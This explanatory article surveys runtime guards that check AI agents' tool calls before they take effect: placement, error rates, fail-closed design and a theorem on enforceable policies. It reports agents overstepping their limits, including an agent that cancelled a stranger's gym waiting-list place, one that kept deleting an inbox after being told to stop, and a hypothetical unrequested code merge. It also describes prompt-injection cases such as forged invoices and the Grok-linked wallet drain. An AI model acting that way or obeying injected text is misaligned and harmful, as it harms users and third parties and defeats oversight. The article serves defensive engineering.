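# Guard Tools for AI Agents: Screening Payments, Addresses, Emails and Code Before the Agent Acts

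## What a guard outside the model is and which harms it targets

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can act through tools. Given a request, it can read a mailbox, pay a bill, change a booking or run a program, then use the result in its next step. A guard, which researchers also call a runtime guardrail, is software outside the model that checks a proposed action before it takes effect, then allows it, blocks it or asks a person to decide. Checking beforehand matters because an agent may have already sent money by the time anyone notices a mistake, whereas a person can ignore a chatbot's bad answer.

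### An assistant with two tools

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a mathematical study of what guards can and cannot ensure, uses the example of an assistant that manages a user's email and payments with two tools, `send_email(to, body)` and `transfer(to, amount)`. Suppose the user types "pay the plumber". The model can only produce text. A program around it, the harness, gives it the request, descriptions of the tools and the latest emails, then reads its output. If the output is a tool call, a structured request such as `transfer("Hill Plumbing", 240)`, the harness passes it to the bank, adds the bank's response to the model's input and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model outputs an ordinary reply to the user.

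The guard runs after the model produces the call and before the harness carries it out, when no money has moved yet. It receives the proposed call, usually with some record of earlier calls, and returns a verdict: allow, block or ask a person. Some guards can also rewrite a call, for instance by lowering the amount.

How the guard reaches a verdict depends on the policy. Ray's assistant must keep its transfers to any one recipient under a daily cap, and must send nothing once the user has revoked its access. Code can check both using a running total and a stored date. These are deterministic rules, meaning that the same input, rules version and recorded state always give the same verdict. The assistant must also never email personal information to anyone off an approved list (an allowlist). Code can check whether the recipient is on the list, but deciding whether a paragraph contains personal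 information requires interpreting the text. For that the guard needs a judge, a model that reads the text and gives an opinion, which can be wrong.

The plumber's email could be a forgery containing a line that tells the assistant to use a different account. This is prompt injection, which is text written into material the agent reads to make it follow someone else's instructions. The user's request and the forged email reach the model in one input, and the model may treat the forged line as an instruction. A guard is more likely to catch this if the harness records provenance, meaning whether each instruction or value came from the user or from untrusted material. The record would show that the payee's name came from the user and the account number from an email.

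*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording what agents do, points out that something can influence an action without justifying it, as when a false entry in an agent's memory causes a payment. It also notes that a correct final answer does not show whether the tool calls behind it were justified. The assistant's closing message, "I've paid the plumber", would read the same whichever account got the money. A filter that reads only the agent's replies to its user would therefore miss a payment to the wrong account, so the guard has to check the tool call itself.

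### The case for a separate check

Developers train models to make the right calls, including when faced with prompt injection, but a model's behaviour is still probabilistic. The same request can produce different calls on different runs, and a small change of wording can shift the odds. If an assistant gets 999 in 1,000 transfers right and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one bad transfer in 1,000 is about 63%. Better training lowers that chance, while a rule in code that refuses any transfer above the cap eliminates one class of bad transfer, provided the code is right and every transfer passes through it.

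A low error rate is harder to accept when people can't reverse the errors. Nobody can take back an email that a stranger has read, and generally no bank can recall a cryptocurrency payment. Compensation, where someone offers it, moves the loss to another party. Ray therefore builds irreversibility into the definition of a guard, which must decide before the action commits, based on what has already happened and what the agent now proposes.

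A verdict can also depend on facts that are not in the conversation, such as whether a payee is on today's sanctions list or how much other sessions of the same assistant have already spent this month. A model cannot work these out, however good its judgement. Many builders give the model a lookup tool, but the model may still fail to call it or to act on the result. A guard runs the lookup on every transfer, whatever the model outputs.

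A guard that is itself a model, or judge, is also probabilistic, and it often sees less of the task than the agent does. A judge that reads the forged email is open to the same kind of manipulation as the agent. The argument from probability therefore favours deterministic rules much more than it favours judges. A judge still offers a second opinion on a narrower question, from a model that has no task to finish. How useful that is depends on how often the judge and the agent go wrong on the same cases.

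The idea is a good deal older than language models. In computer security, an execution monitor watches a running program step by step and steps in before the program breaks a policy. Ray traces the theory to the computer scientist Fred Schneider, who in 2000 characterised what such monitors can enforce: safety properties, meaning policies whose every violation shows up at some definite step. A daily cap fits, since there is always one particular transfer that would exceed it, and the monitor can refuse that one. (Some sensible policies do not fit, which puts a limit on what rules can enforce.)

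According to Ray, agents fit this picture poorly in four ways. A fallible judge may have to decide whether an action breaks the policy. The action's effects may be permanent. Actions carry unbounded data, such as arbitrary recipients and message texts. And outsiders can influence what the agent proposes through the material it reads. The last seems to me the biggest change from ordinary software, because an attacker may need only a persuasive paragraph instead of the code flaw that is usually required.

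### Four sources of harm and four kinds of damage

A guard can only be judged against a particular kind of harm. Harms differ in where they come from and what they damage, and these vary independently. A harm may come from an outside attacker, a mistake by the agent, the agent overstepping its task, or a user asking for something harmful. The damage may be money lost or unlawfully paid, data disclosed, unwanted messages, or harmful code and deleted data. Combining the four sources with the four kinds of damage gives sixteen cases. The table gives an invented example of each, for an assistant that can also run commands and change bookings.

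| Source of harm | Money lost or unlawfully paid | Data disclosed | Unwanted messages | Harmful code or deleted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside attacker | A forged invoice redirects a payment | An email gets the agent to forward tax records | A web page gets the agent to mail a scam to all contacts | A booby-trapped package steals passwords |
| Agent's mistake | The agent pays 2,400 where the bill says 240 | It attaches the wrong file | It replies to a whole mailing list | It deletes the wrong folder |
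| Agent oversteps its task | It buys an upgrade to get a booking through | It uploads a customer list to an outside service for sorting | It writes to the user's manager to hurry an approval | It cancels a stranger's booking to free a place |
| User asks for harm | The user orders a payment to a sanctioned firm | The user has an employer's secrets sent out | The user orders a stream of abusive emails | The user orders the agent to wipe a former employer's server |

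The columns mostly determine which tool the guard has to watch, and the rows determine what it has to compare the call with. Guards differ most in this comparison. To catch an attack, a guard can check provenance, such as whether the account number came from the user. To catch a mistake, it can compare the call with a record, such as the amount on the invoice. Overstepping is harder to catch because the call may be well formed, accurate and free of outside influence, yet still be something the user never asked for. To detect that, the guard needs some statement of what the task allows.

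When the user is harmful, the standard for judging an action has to come from outside the conversation, either from the law or from the company that runs the agent. Asking the user to confirm, the usual fallback, is worthless here because the user will say yes. It can work well against a forged invoice if the user checks the account number. The same safeguard can therefore be strong in one row and useless in another, even within the same column.

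The rows are not always easy to tell apart. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* mentions an AI assistant that repeatedly deleted a Meta executive's email inbox, even after being told several times to stop. The damage is deleted data, but the source could be a mistake or an agent overstepping its task, depending on what the executive had asked for. Engadget also suspects that some of these stories are partly marketing stunts, since an agent that goes too far still looks powerful.

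### The Bankr wallets

Bankr is a cryptocurrency trading service whose AI agent carries out instructions that users type in plain language, such as swapping one token for another. The service automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with its bot, according to Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026). On 19 May 2026 Bankr announced that an attacker had gained access to 14 of these wallets. It had halted transactions as a precaution after reports of compromised wallets, before it arrived at that number, according to BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached*. The company promised to reimburse the victims. Some users reported losing as much as $150,000 from a single wallet, but nobody had confirmed a total.

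Bankr confirmed that 14 wallets were accessed, but its announcement gave no cause. SlowMist, a blockchain security firm, attributes the case to prompt injection that targeted the trust between two agents, Bankr's bot and Grok, the chatbot built into X. Some signs, however, point elsewhere. One victim, the entrepreneur Austen Allred, found no trace of anyone else logging in to his Bankr account. Bitcoinist took this to suggest that the attacker had obtained the private keys, the secret codes that authorise payments from a wallet, some other way. Bankr also told users to check their computers and phones for malware.

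A guard could have checked the thefts only if the attacker worked through the agent. Each theft would then have been a tool call with a recipient and an amount, and the guard could have compared the recipient with an allowlist or the amount with a cap. An attacker who had the keys could have carried out the thefts without the agent, so a guard would have had no call to check.

Reports tend to conflate this case with an earlier one that is easier to classify. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) records that an attacker used a message on X to get Grok and Bankr's bot to transfer 3 billion DRB tokens, worth between $150,000 and $200,000, out of a single wallet. The entry, dated 4 May, is labelled as having an AI-written summary, so the details deserve some caution. It describes a prompt injection that led to a payment, so the case belongs in the attacker's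 row and the money column.

### The gym waiting list

On 10 August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported on a man who had asked an AI agent to book his gym classes. The AI Incident Database's *Gym members* page dates the incident to 30 April and identifies the model as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and the agent software as OpenClaw. The agent first found that it could reserve classes far beyond the gym's normal booking window. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* says the agent offered to make such bookings for the user, while Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) says it made them.

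Then the man, who was fourth on the waiting list for a class, asked whether there was a way to move him up. The booking system did not check whether the person cancelling a reservation was the person who held it. The agent tried this out on the member at the top of the list, and the cancellation went through. Its message to the user reported that he had moved from fourth to third. When he asked for the other member to go back on the list, the answer was that the agent had no way to restore the place. (Some coverage has the stranger thrown out of the class. What the stranger lost was a place on the waiting list.)

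Nobody attacked this agent, and the user had not asked it to remove anyone, only if there was a way. The AI Incident Database says the removal happened while the agent was testing the capability, but a test on a live system has real effects. ASD (2026), a notice from the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber-security agency, connects the case with specification gaming, where an agent takes a shortcut that technically achieves the goal but conflicts with what the user meant. It advises people to keep agents to low-risk tasks and have a person review and approve their actions, particularly where other users are involved.

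An allowlist of sites would not have caught this, because the gym's system was the right site. A list of permitted functions might well have failed too, since a booking assistant needs to be able to cancel. The rule "cancel only reservations that belong to this user" would have worked. It is short and deterministic, but somebody has to think of it beforehand, and the guard needs data on who holds each reservation. The gym's software provider was better placed to enforce the rule than any guard on the user's side, but had not done so. Human approval would probably also have worked if the request had read "remove another member from the list?" instead of "update waiting list?".

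These cases show that such harms happen, but they are little help in estimating how often, because nobody counts the uneventful bookings and transfers. That frequency greatly affects what a guard is like to use day to day.

### Misses and false blocks

A guard can make two kinds of error. Its miss rate is the share of harmful actions it allows, and its false-block rate is the share of legitimate actions it stops. When a guard blocks a payment, the user wants to know how likely it is that the payment was actually harmful, and neither rate measures that.

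Suppose a guard with a miss rate of 10% and a false-block rate of 1% screens 10,000 tool calls, of which 10 are harmful. It stops 9 of the harmful calls and about 100 of the 9,990 legitimate ones. Only about 8% of its roughly 109 blocks are therefore correct, and the rest warn people about legitimate calls.

In general, if *p* is the share of calls that are harmful, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-block rate, the share of blocks that are right is

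*p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*].

With *p* as small as 0.001, the share of blocks that are correct depends mostly on the false-block rate. Halving the miss rate to 5% raises that share only from about 8% to about 9%, while cutting the false-block rate from 1% to 0.1% raises it to 47%. The share also depends on how common harmful calls are where the guard runs. If 100 of the 10,000 calls were harmful, the original guard would be right in about 48% of its blocks.

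At an 8% hit rate, the guard stops about 11 legitimate calls for each harmful one. It is still well worth using if the harmful call would have emptied a bank account and each false block delays a user by only ten seconds. It is a poor choice if each false block wastes an hour of work, or if people get so used to the warnings that they approve everything. False blocks are a bigger problem for agents because agents make many calls in a row. If a task takes 20 legitimate calls and the errors are independent, a false-block rate of 1% per call interrupts about 18% of harmless tasks at least once.

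Both rates depend on the guard and on the mix of calls it screens. A judge that misses 10% of ordinary mistakes may miss far more when an attacker chooses the wording, and Ray shows formally that calibration on benign data does not by itself carry over to attacks. Anyone publishing a miss rate should therefore name the row of the grid it applies to.

They also count only the calls that reach the guard. A safeguard's coverage is the share of an agent's actions, or of the kinds of harm, that it checks at all. A guard with low coverage can let through many harmful actions even if its miss rate is low. If half of the harmful actions go through a route that the guard does not check, the guard with the 10% miss rate lets through 55% of all harmful actions.

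## Where the check sits and which actions reach it

Builders have put guards on the network, inside the agent's own program, and in the operating system beneath it. A guard's location determines which calls reach it. Guards differ much less in how they handle those calls. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes an open-source guard that takes the usual steps in a simple form. It intercepts the call, extracts the text from its arguments, scans that text for signs of risk, compares the call with written policies, returns a verdict and logs it.

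### One call through AEGIS

AEGIS handles the call with a small library inside the agent's program and a separate server, its gateway, which produces the verdict. A developer installs the library by adding two lines of code. When the program starts, the library modifies the packages the program uses to communicate with the model, so that every reply from the model goes through AEGIS first. The library has versions for 14 agent frameworks, which are ready-made kits for building harnesses. When a reply contains a tool call, the library sends the tool's name and arguments to the gateway and pauses the program until the verdict comes back.

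In one worked example, a customer-support agent calls `send_email` to send alice@example.com a message whose body contains a customer's US social security number and a card number. The gateway first collects the text in the call's arguments. Since arguments can contain lists inside lists, it searches up to 32 levels deep and stops after 10,000 pieces of text. If it stops early, it flags the call as suspicious instead of treating the unread part as clean.

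Next it compares the text with 22 patterns in seven categories, such as destructive database commands, paths to password files and personal data. It gives more weight to the text than to the tool's name, so it still treats a dangerous command as dangerous when the tool has a harmless name. In the example, the scan reports three kinds of personal data: a social security number, a card number and an email address. The email address belongs to Alice, the recipient. Every email has a recipient, so that match means little, but pattern matching can't distinguish a recipient's address from one in a leaked customer list.

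AEGIS runs its policy check last. Each policy is a template that the arguments must fit. One published example rejects any database query containing words such as DELETE or DROP, so the agent can only read. Developers can describe a policy in ordinary language and have a model turn it into a template, but the check itself is a deterministic rule that runs without the model.

If a call breaks a policy, the gateway blocks it. If it breaks no policy but the scan rated it high or critical risk, the verdict is pending and the call waits for a person to review it. All other calls go through. The email to Alice is rated high risk, so its verdict is pending. The library checks the gateway every two seconds for the reviewer's decision, for up to five minutes, while the agent waits.

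Whatever the verdict, the gateway logs the call. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint, from the new entry together with the fingerprint of the entry before it:

*H*ₙ = SHA-256(*data*ₙ, *H*ₙ₋₁).

Editing an old entry changes its fingerprint, which then no longer matches the entries that follow. A digital signature also ties each entry to one agent. An auditor can therefore detect tampering but cannot tell from the chain whether the verdicts were right.

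The forged plumber's invoice would probably get past the scan, since none of the seven categories concerns payees. A policy could stop the transfer if somebody had written one, because a template can list the permitted accounts or set a maximum amount. However, a template can't enforce a daily cap, because it applies to one call at a time and a cap needs a running total.

AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks that Yuan and colleagues assembled from well-known published techniques. The result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people wrote the patterns and assembled the attacks, and they expect the rules to miss new variants. The test on legitimate calls is more informative. AEGIS blocked six of 500, a false-block rate of 1.2%, but with only six events the true rate could plausibly be between 0.5% and 2.6%.

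All six false blocks were on ordinary database queries with an "or" in their conditions, a pattern that resembles a known attack. An agent that queries databases all day may hit this error repeatedly, while one that writes emails may never see it, so the average false-block rate describes neither well.

Over 1,000 calls on a local installation, AEGIS added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were under 23.1 milliseconds. The accompanying graph gives slightly different values. Users will hardly notice the delay, because a model typically needs between one and 30 seconds to produce its output.

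Guards that use a judge are much slower. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes one that took 1.57 seconds per step, while the agent took 3.75. Over a task of 20 calls, that adds about half a minute, compared with less than a fifth of a second for AEGIS. But the judge also gives a reason for its verdict and, when it refers a call to a person, writes the question for that person to answer.

### When a check cannot run

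A guard may need a network connection, a current list, another company's server or a model, and any of them can be unavailable. When one is, the guard has neither found a problem nor ruled one out. How it reports this matters because the harness acts on the report.

The security firm Socket lists the *agent-guards* package in its software catalogue, along with the developer's description of version 0.4.0, from August 2026. According to the developer's description, the package bundles six tools, which check software packages, untrusted text, payees, email, code and web requests. All six use deterministic rules, and every verdict includes the version of the rules behind it. Some checks, such as scanning a text for passwords, run entirely on the user's machine, while others, such as searching for a payee on a sanctions list, need the network.

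In an earlier version, four of the network checks returned "not sanctioned", "no known vulnerabilities", "not a honeypot" (a token that people can buy but not sell) and "safe" when the lookup had failed or never started. Users could not have distinguished these results from real clearances. The fault is also hard to find in testing because it appears only when an outside service is down, and the result looks like a pass. The developer's rule is now that a check that did not run is not a pass, and the current version reports that it could not check and returns no verdict.

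The developer also discloses other weaknesses. According to Glama's *Agent Guards* page, a directory entry with a later copy of the description, he built the package alone, with heavy use of AI agents, and calls it a tripwire rather than a blocker. On his own collection of test cases, it caught 32 of 40 attacks and raised no false alarms on 11 ordinary inputs. He deliberately keeps known misses in the collection, so the 80% catch rate doesn't show that the package is worse than AEGIS. Eleven inputs are also too few to reveal much about false blocks, because a guard that wrongly stopped a tenth of legitimate calls would still have about a 31% chance of allowing all 11.

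When a guard reports that it could not check a call, somebody still has to decide whether the call goes ahead. A system fails open if it lets calls through when its check breaks down, and fails closed if it blocks them. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a guard against leaks of confidential data to coding agents. The guard fails closed when its judge takes longer than ten seconds, when the answer is unreadable, when the service returns an error, or when the program does not recognise the decision. The stated reason is that nobody can undo a leak, whereas a false alarm only inconveniences a developer.

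Whether that argument holds depends on how rare harmful calls are. In the earlier example, 10 of 10,000 calls are harmful. If the guard's lookup service is down for a random 1% of the calls, those 100 calls include 0.1 harmful calls on average, so failing closed holds up about 1,000 legitimate calls for every harmful one it stops. That may well be worthwhile for a payment that can't be reversed, particularly if the harness can retry a minute later, but it is not worthwhile for looking up tomorrow's appointments. This estimate also holds only if outages are unrelated to attacks, and an attacker may have reason to cause an outage.

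Stopping can itself be dangerous. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a study of guards for robots, uses failing closed as the default but notes that this may cause failures when timing is critical. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), also about robots, partly addresses the problem by approving a small set of emergency actions in advance, such as stopping all motion or calling for a person, so that they remain available when the main check is down. An office agent could have a similar list, with cancelling a pending transfer as an obvious candidate.

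A guard can also run without error and check nothing. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is a set of seven free packages released in April 2026. Its core, according to Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026), is a policy engine that intercepts each of the agent's actions and applies written rules before the action takes effect. If an error occurs during the check, the toolkit denies the action. But if nobody has loaded any rules, it allows every action, according to Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* page, and the dashboard still shows the agent as governed. A stricter mode denies whatever the rules do not expressly permit.

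Incomplete checks seem to be common. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, examined 496 places in 40 popular open-source agent systems where a program calls a model and acts on its output. For each, they worked out which checks the task required, without looking at the code, and then compared these with the checks in the code. In 82% of cases the program checked something both before and after the call, but only 5.3% had all the required checks.

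Language models did most of that analysis, with people reviewing every step, and only some of the 496 places are guards. Still, a few careless projects can't explain a gap this wide, so a buyer learns little from hearing that a product "checks every call".

### Four places to put the check

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) distinguishes four broad positions for a guard, each of which gives it different information: a gateway in front of the tool servers, the harness's permission step, a policy engine in the agent's process, and the operating system's kernel.

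Many agents reach their tools through tool servers, separate programs that each offer functions such as searching a ticket system. The usual standard is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). According to Microsoft, MCP has no step where a rule decides whether a call may run. A gateway between the agent and the servers can add this step by forwarding or refusing each request. Microsoft's toolkit can serve as such a gateway.

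The simpler alternative is to put the rules in the model's prompt and rely on the model to follow them. In an internal Microsoft test with 45 adversarial and 15 valid prompts, this led to policy violations in 26.67% of cases, apparently 12 of the 45 adversarial prompts. The sample is small and Microsoft has its own toolkit to promote, but few companies would want a payment rule that fails at close to that rate.

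Roe-Meschke and Johnson, in *WriteGuard*, explain why the internet company Cloudflare, whose agents use 27 tool servers, chose a gateway for its own staff. Controls on employees' machines behave differently from one harness to the next, and users can switch them off, whereas a gateway applies the same policy to everyone. WriteGuard assigns each tool a risk level. An agent may read and comment on a proposed code change, and WriteGuard labels the comment as an agent's work. The agent may not merge the change, because merging usually deploys the code.

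In one of their examples, an engineer asks an agent to help review a change and the agent merges it. This clearly oversteps the agent's task, and WriteGuard blocks the merge without using any information about the task. As a result, it also stops the agent from merging when the engineer wants it to.

A rule that covers a whole tool is often too coarse. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), which describes a design for agents that manage servers, gives the example of `scale(deployment, 0)`. The `scale` function sets how many copies of a service are running, which is routine, but setting the number to zero shuts the service down. The design's gateway therefore passes the arguments to a policy engine, along with the identities of the agent and the user.

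The harness's permission step sits closer to the model. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) lists several popular harnesses and frameworks with a hook for this step, including Claude Code, Cursor and LangChain. A hook is a point where the harness pauses to run a developer's own code. The hook is part of the harness, so it runs even when a prompt injection has caused the model to request the call.

AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* describes a hook in Amazon's agent kit that receives the tool's name and parameters and can cancel the call. Amazon's older filters could not do this because they check only the text going into and out of the model. The harness also has the session history, including the user's request, which a guard needs to recognise when the agent goes beyond what the user asked for.

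In its basic form, the agent-guards package is a tool server, so its checks run only if the model calls them. A plug-in for Claude Code uses hooks to run three of the checks automatically, adding 64 to 96 milliseconds to each tool call. Of these three, only the check on package names runs before an action, while the other two scan edited code and fetched web pages afterwards. The automatic checks never use the network, so a sanctions lookup, the check that most needs to happen on every payment, still runs only if the model calls it.

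A policy engine in the agent's process applies its rules just before the program runs a tool. It can work with the actual values, for instance by comparing an amount as a number. According to Toyoda and colleagues, a check at this point has access to the argument values but not to the tool's name or the session, though they are not quite consistent about how far permission steps can also inspect arguments. Checking inside one process is also fast. Microsoft's engine evaluates its rules in less than 0.1 milliseconds, while a message between agents on different machines takes 5 to 50 milliseconds.

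Microsoft's toolkit checks each call separately. According to Microsoft, it does not detect a harmful sequence of calls that are each permitted, and its log records what the agent attempted but not whether the action succeeded.

The last position is in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs have to go through the kernel to open a file, start another program or connect to the network. A guard there can check both the agent and the programs it starts, whereas a guard at the tool call can check only the request that started those programs.

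*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard of this kind. One of its rules stops an agent from committing code until the tests have passed, and the agent gets an explanation instead of a bare error. ActPlane slowed agents' work by 1.9% and a heavy software build by up to 8.4%. On 361 personal-assistant tasks, it used rules that an agent had written beforehand and prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour that occurred without it.

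The kernel has access to file paths, network addresses and the history of each process, but not to tool names or user requests, and ActPlane does not read what is in the files. Zheng and colleagues collected 1,361 policies from the instruction files of 64 software projects. About 29% concerned a single system event and 16% a sequence of events, so a kernel rule could in principle enforce about 45%. Another 38% depended on the contents of files, and the rest on matters such as style or reasoning.

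*AgentBouncer* (2026) tries to close this gap by giving a judge each request to the kernel along with the agent's task and current tool call. This restores the context, but the check again depends on a judge that can make mistakes.

A kernel guard is close to useless for the assistant that pays the plumber, because every transfer appears at the kernel as an encrypted connection to the same bank. A gateway or a permission step has the payee and the amount. For an agent that writes and runs programs, the kernel guard has the advantage, because much of what happens never appears as a separate tool call.

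### How much each position covers

To quantify these differences, Toyoda and colleagues listed 15 action paths, which are routes by which a model's decision can lead to a real effect, such as a request to a remote tool server. They also defined eight arrangements of guards, including one with no guard. For every combination of path and arrangement, they worked out whether the action would pass through the point where the guard sits. The table shows how many paths each arrangement always checks. Whether a few others are checked depends on the details of the installation.

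| Arrangement | Information available to the guard | Paths always checked, of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | None | 0 |
| Gateway for remote tool servers | Tool request with its arguments | 1 |
| The same gateway, with direct outgoing connections blocked | Tool request with its arguments | 1, and the block prevents one more |
| The same gateway and block, with local tool servers also behind the gateway | Tool request with its arguments | 3, and the block prevents one more |
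| Harness permission step | Tool name, arguments and session | 5 |
| Harness permission step plus gateway | Both sets of information | 5 |
| Policy engine in the agent's process | Argument values | 5 |
| Operating-system kernel | File paths, network addresses and process history | 13 |

The numbers are low because a guard checks only what passes through the place where it sits, and most guards sit where tool calls pass. Five of the 15 paths pass through none of the positions above the kernel. Adding a gateway alongside the permission step gives the guards more information about calls they already check, but it doesn't cover paths that bypass both.

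Stated like that, the result is close to a truism, and combinations can still be useful. For instance, the block on direct connections covers a path that the permission step does not check, so using the two together would cover more than either alone.

To test their table, Toyoda and colleagues ran 15 prepared actions under each arrangement. The actions use only four of the 15 paths, and the matching numbers are a coincidence. The harness replayed the same actions each time without a model, so that any difference between runs came from the guard.

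A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened on the machine, and the researchers compared this record with the guard's own log, because a guard cannot log an action that never reached it. Before each run, the guard also had to refuse a test action that its rules forbade. This test would expose a guard running without any rules, the state that Microsoft warns about.

The guards were real products where possible, with Microsoft's toolkit as the main gateway and ActPlane as the guard in the kernel. On the four paths tested, the gateways and the guards in the harness matched the predictions in the table. A permission step and a gateway together checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect unchecked. The counts for the plain gateway were the same in a second harness, OpenClaw, which suggests that the check's position matters more than the choice of harness, at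 least in that arrangement.

A guard in the kernel could check at most 13 paths, but ActPlane, the only kernel guard in the test, checked just seven of the 15 actions and stopped one. A kernel guard checks only the kinds of event for which its developers have installed a hook, and ActPlane has fewer hooks than the kernel position allows. It also loaded on only one of the three kernel versions that the researchers tried.

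Of the 15 actions, the permission step and gateway checked only the seven tool calls, while ActPlane checked only seven of the other eight. Together they would have checked 14, if each guard had worked as it did on its own. Nobody ran them together, but the counts support the researchers' advice to pair a guard in the harness with one in the kernel. Builders who have done so are probably few. Gateways form the largest group among the products that Toyoda and colleagues classified, mostly from documentation, and ActPlane was the only kernel guard they could find to test.

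The findings for 11 of the 15 paths rest on analysis alone. The researchers drew up the list of paths in discussion with two AI models, and dividing the paths differently would give different totals. "Checked" here means only that the action passed a point where the guard could have stopped it, and a badly written rule may still have let it through. ActPlane's single refusal shows that it can stop an action but doesn't establish its miss rate.

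The count also gives every path equal weight, although agents use them very unequally. An assistant whose only tools are a mailbox and a bank account on remote servers may do nearly everything through the single path that a plain gateway checks. A coding agent may use a dozen. A builder needs to know the guard's coverage of the harmful actions that this particular agent could take. If that coverage is *c* and the guard's miss rate on the calls it receives is *m*, the share of all harmful actions that get through is

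1 − *c*(1 − *m*).

If a guard misses 10% of the harmful actions it checks, and 99% of harmful actions reach it, about 11% get through. If only seven in 15 reach it, 58% get through, and 53% would get through even if the guard missed none of those it checked. When so many actions bypass the guard, improving its rules helps much less than adding a second guard elsewhere.

Removing a tool can be simpler than guarding it. Weng and colleagues rank safeguards by what it takes to break them. An instruction in the prompt fails whenever the model errs, and a check in code fails if the code has a bug, but a model cannot misuse a tool it does not have. For example, an assistant that reads mail and pays bills does not need a command line, so its builder can leave it out instead of writing a guard for commands.

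## What rules can guarantee and what judgement costs

A guard that receives every call can still give the wrong verdict. How often it does depends largely on whether its policy requires only recorded facts or also interpretation. Of the three policies for Ray's assistant, the daily cap and the revocation of access need only recorded facts, while the ban on emailing personal data to unapproved recipients also needs a judge.

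To enforce the cap, the guard keeps a running total *s* for each payee on each day. When the agent proposes a transfer of amount *v*, the guard allows it if

*s* + *v* ≤ *c*,

where *c* is the cap, and then adds *v* to the total. With a cap of 500, a plumber who has already received 400 today can receive another 100 but not another 240. Each new day starts a new total. The date has to come from a clock that the agent cannot influence, because an agent that supplied its own dates could start a new total at any time.

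Checking for revocation is even simpler because it requires only one recorded fact. Neither check reads the plumber's email, so nothing in it can change the verdict.

Personal data is harder to detect with rules. "Mrs Patel is back from hospital on Friday" discloses something about her health but contains no number or keyword that a pattern would obviously match.

### Which policies a guard can enforce

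Ray proves a theorem about which policies a guard can enforce when it must decide before an irreversible action. It treats a policy *P* as the set of action sequences that *P* permits. The sequences are infinite because nobody fixes in advance when the assistant will stop.

The theorem turns on safety properties, the policies whose every breach shows at some definite step. In symbols, *P* is a safety property if for every sequence *x* that is not in *P* there is some step *n* such that

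*x*₁*x*₂…*x*ₙ*y* ∉ *P* for every continuation *y*.

No later step can undo the violation at step *n*. For the daily cap, step *n* is the transfer that takes the total over 500. The theorem also uses Good(*P*), the set of finite sequences that have not yet broken the policy.

To enforce a policy, a guard must be sound, meaning that the actions that take effect never break the policy, whatever the agent proposes. It must also be transparent, meaning that it changes nothing if everything the agent proposes complies. Without the transparency requirement, a guard that blocked every action would count as enforcing the policy.

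For any policy that permits at least one sequence, Ray's result is

a guard can enforce *P* ⇔ *P* is a safety property and Good(*P*) ∈ RA[*T*; Π].

The last part means the guard can work out, from its memory and the facts it receives, whether the next action would break the policy. RA stands for register automata, simple machines with a limited set of memory slots and counters. *T* is the set of tests the rules may use, such as comparing a total with a fixed number, and Π is the set of outside facts, such as whether a payee is on a list.

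One direction of the proof builds a guard that tracks the sequence of actions so far and refuses any action that would lead out of Good(*P*). The guard is sound because an agent can break a safety property only by taking such an action, and transparent because a compliant agent never proposes one.

For the other direction, suppose that *P* is not a safety property. Then there is a forbidden sequence, every beginning of which can be extended to a permitted one. At each step the agent might be carrying out a permitted sequence, so transparency requires the guard to allow the action. The guard therefore allows every action, and the whole forbidden sequence takes effect.

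Ray's example of a policy that fails is "every payment is eventually confirmed". Suppose the agent pays the plumber and no confirmation arrives. After a week, or even a year, the policy is still unbroken because the confirmation could come the next day, so no breach can be seen at any step.

However, the guard has to decide as soon as the agent proposes the payment. If it blocks the payment, it may stop one that the plumber would have confirmed, so the guard is not transparent. If it allows the payment and no confirmation ever comes, the money has gone and the guard is not sound. Ray shows that letting the guard rewrite calls or choose at random does not help.

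Monitors described in older theory could enforce this policy by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives. A guard that must allow or refuse each call immediately can't do this, but a builder can often change the policy instead. "No new payment to a payee while an earlier one is unconfirmed" is a safety property, and a guard can enforce it by recording whether each payee has an unconfirmed payment. Adding a deadline, such as "confirmed within seven days", is less useful. It gives the breach a definite time, but a guard can't prevent the breach because it happens when time runs out, not when the agent makes a call.

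The theorem's guarantee also assumes that the guard's facts are correct. If the guard totals payments by payee name and two names lead to the same account, that account can receive twice the cap. The theorem does not cover what the agent does after a refusal.

### Writing the rules

Someone has to write the policy in a form that the guard can run. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for this, in which each rule consists of an event, a condition and a response. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to their son, Bob. The rule applies to every transfer and asks the user to confirm if the recipient is not a verified family member. The payment to the son goes through, but a payment to a new colleague also called Bob would need the user's confirmation.

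A rule in this form may not be as deterministic as it looks. Checking for a family member can be a simple lookup, but Wang and colleagues also suggest checking whether a message contains sensitive information, which may need a judge. One of the available responses has a model examine the agent's plan, so the final decision again depends on judgement. Ray classes AgentSpec among the guards that enforce safety properties exactly, but only for rules whose conditions code can check.

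In tests on agents that run code, AgentSpec's rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions and added only milliseconds of delay. Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules for robot agents. About 96% of the actions these rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 71% of all hazardous actions. So a deterministic guard can have a high miss rate too, if its rules are incomplete. But its misses are repeatable, so a developer who finds one can fix it.

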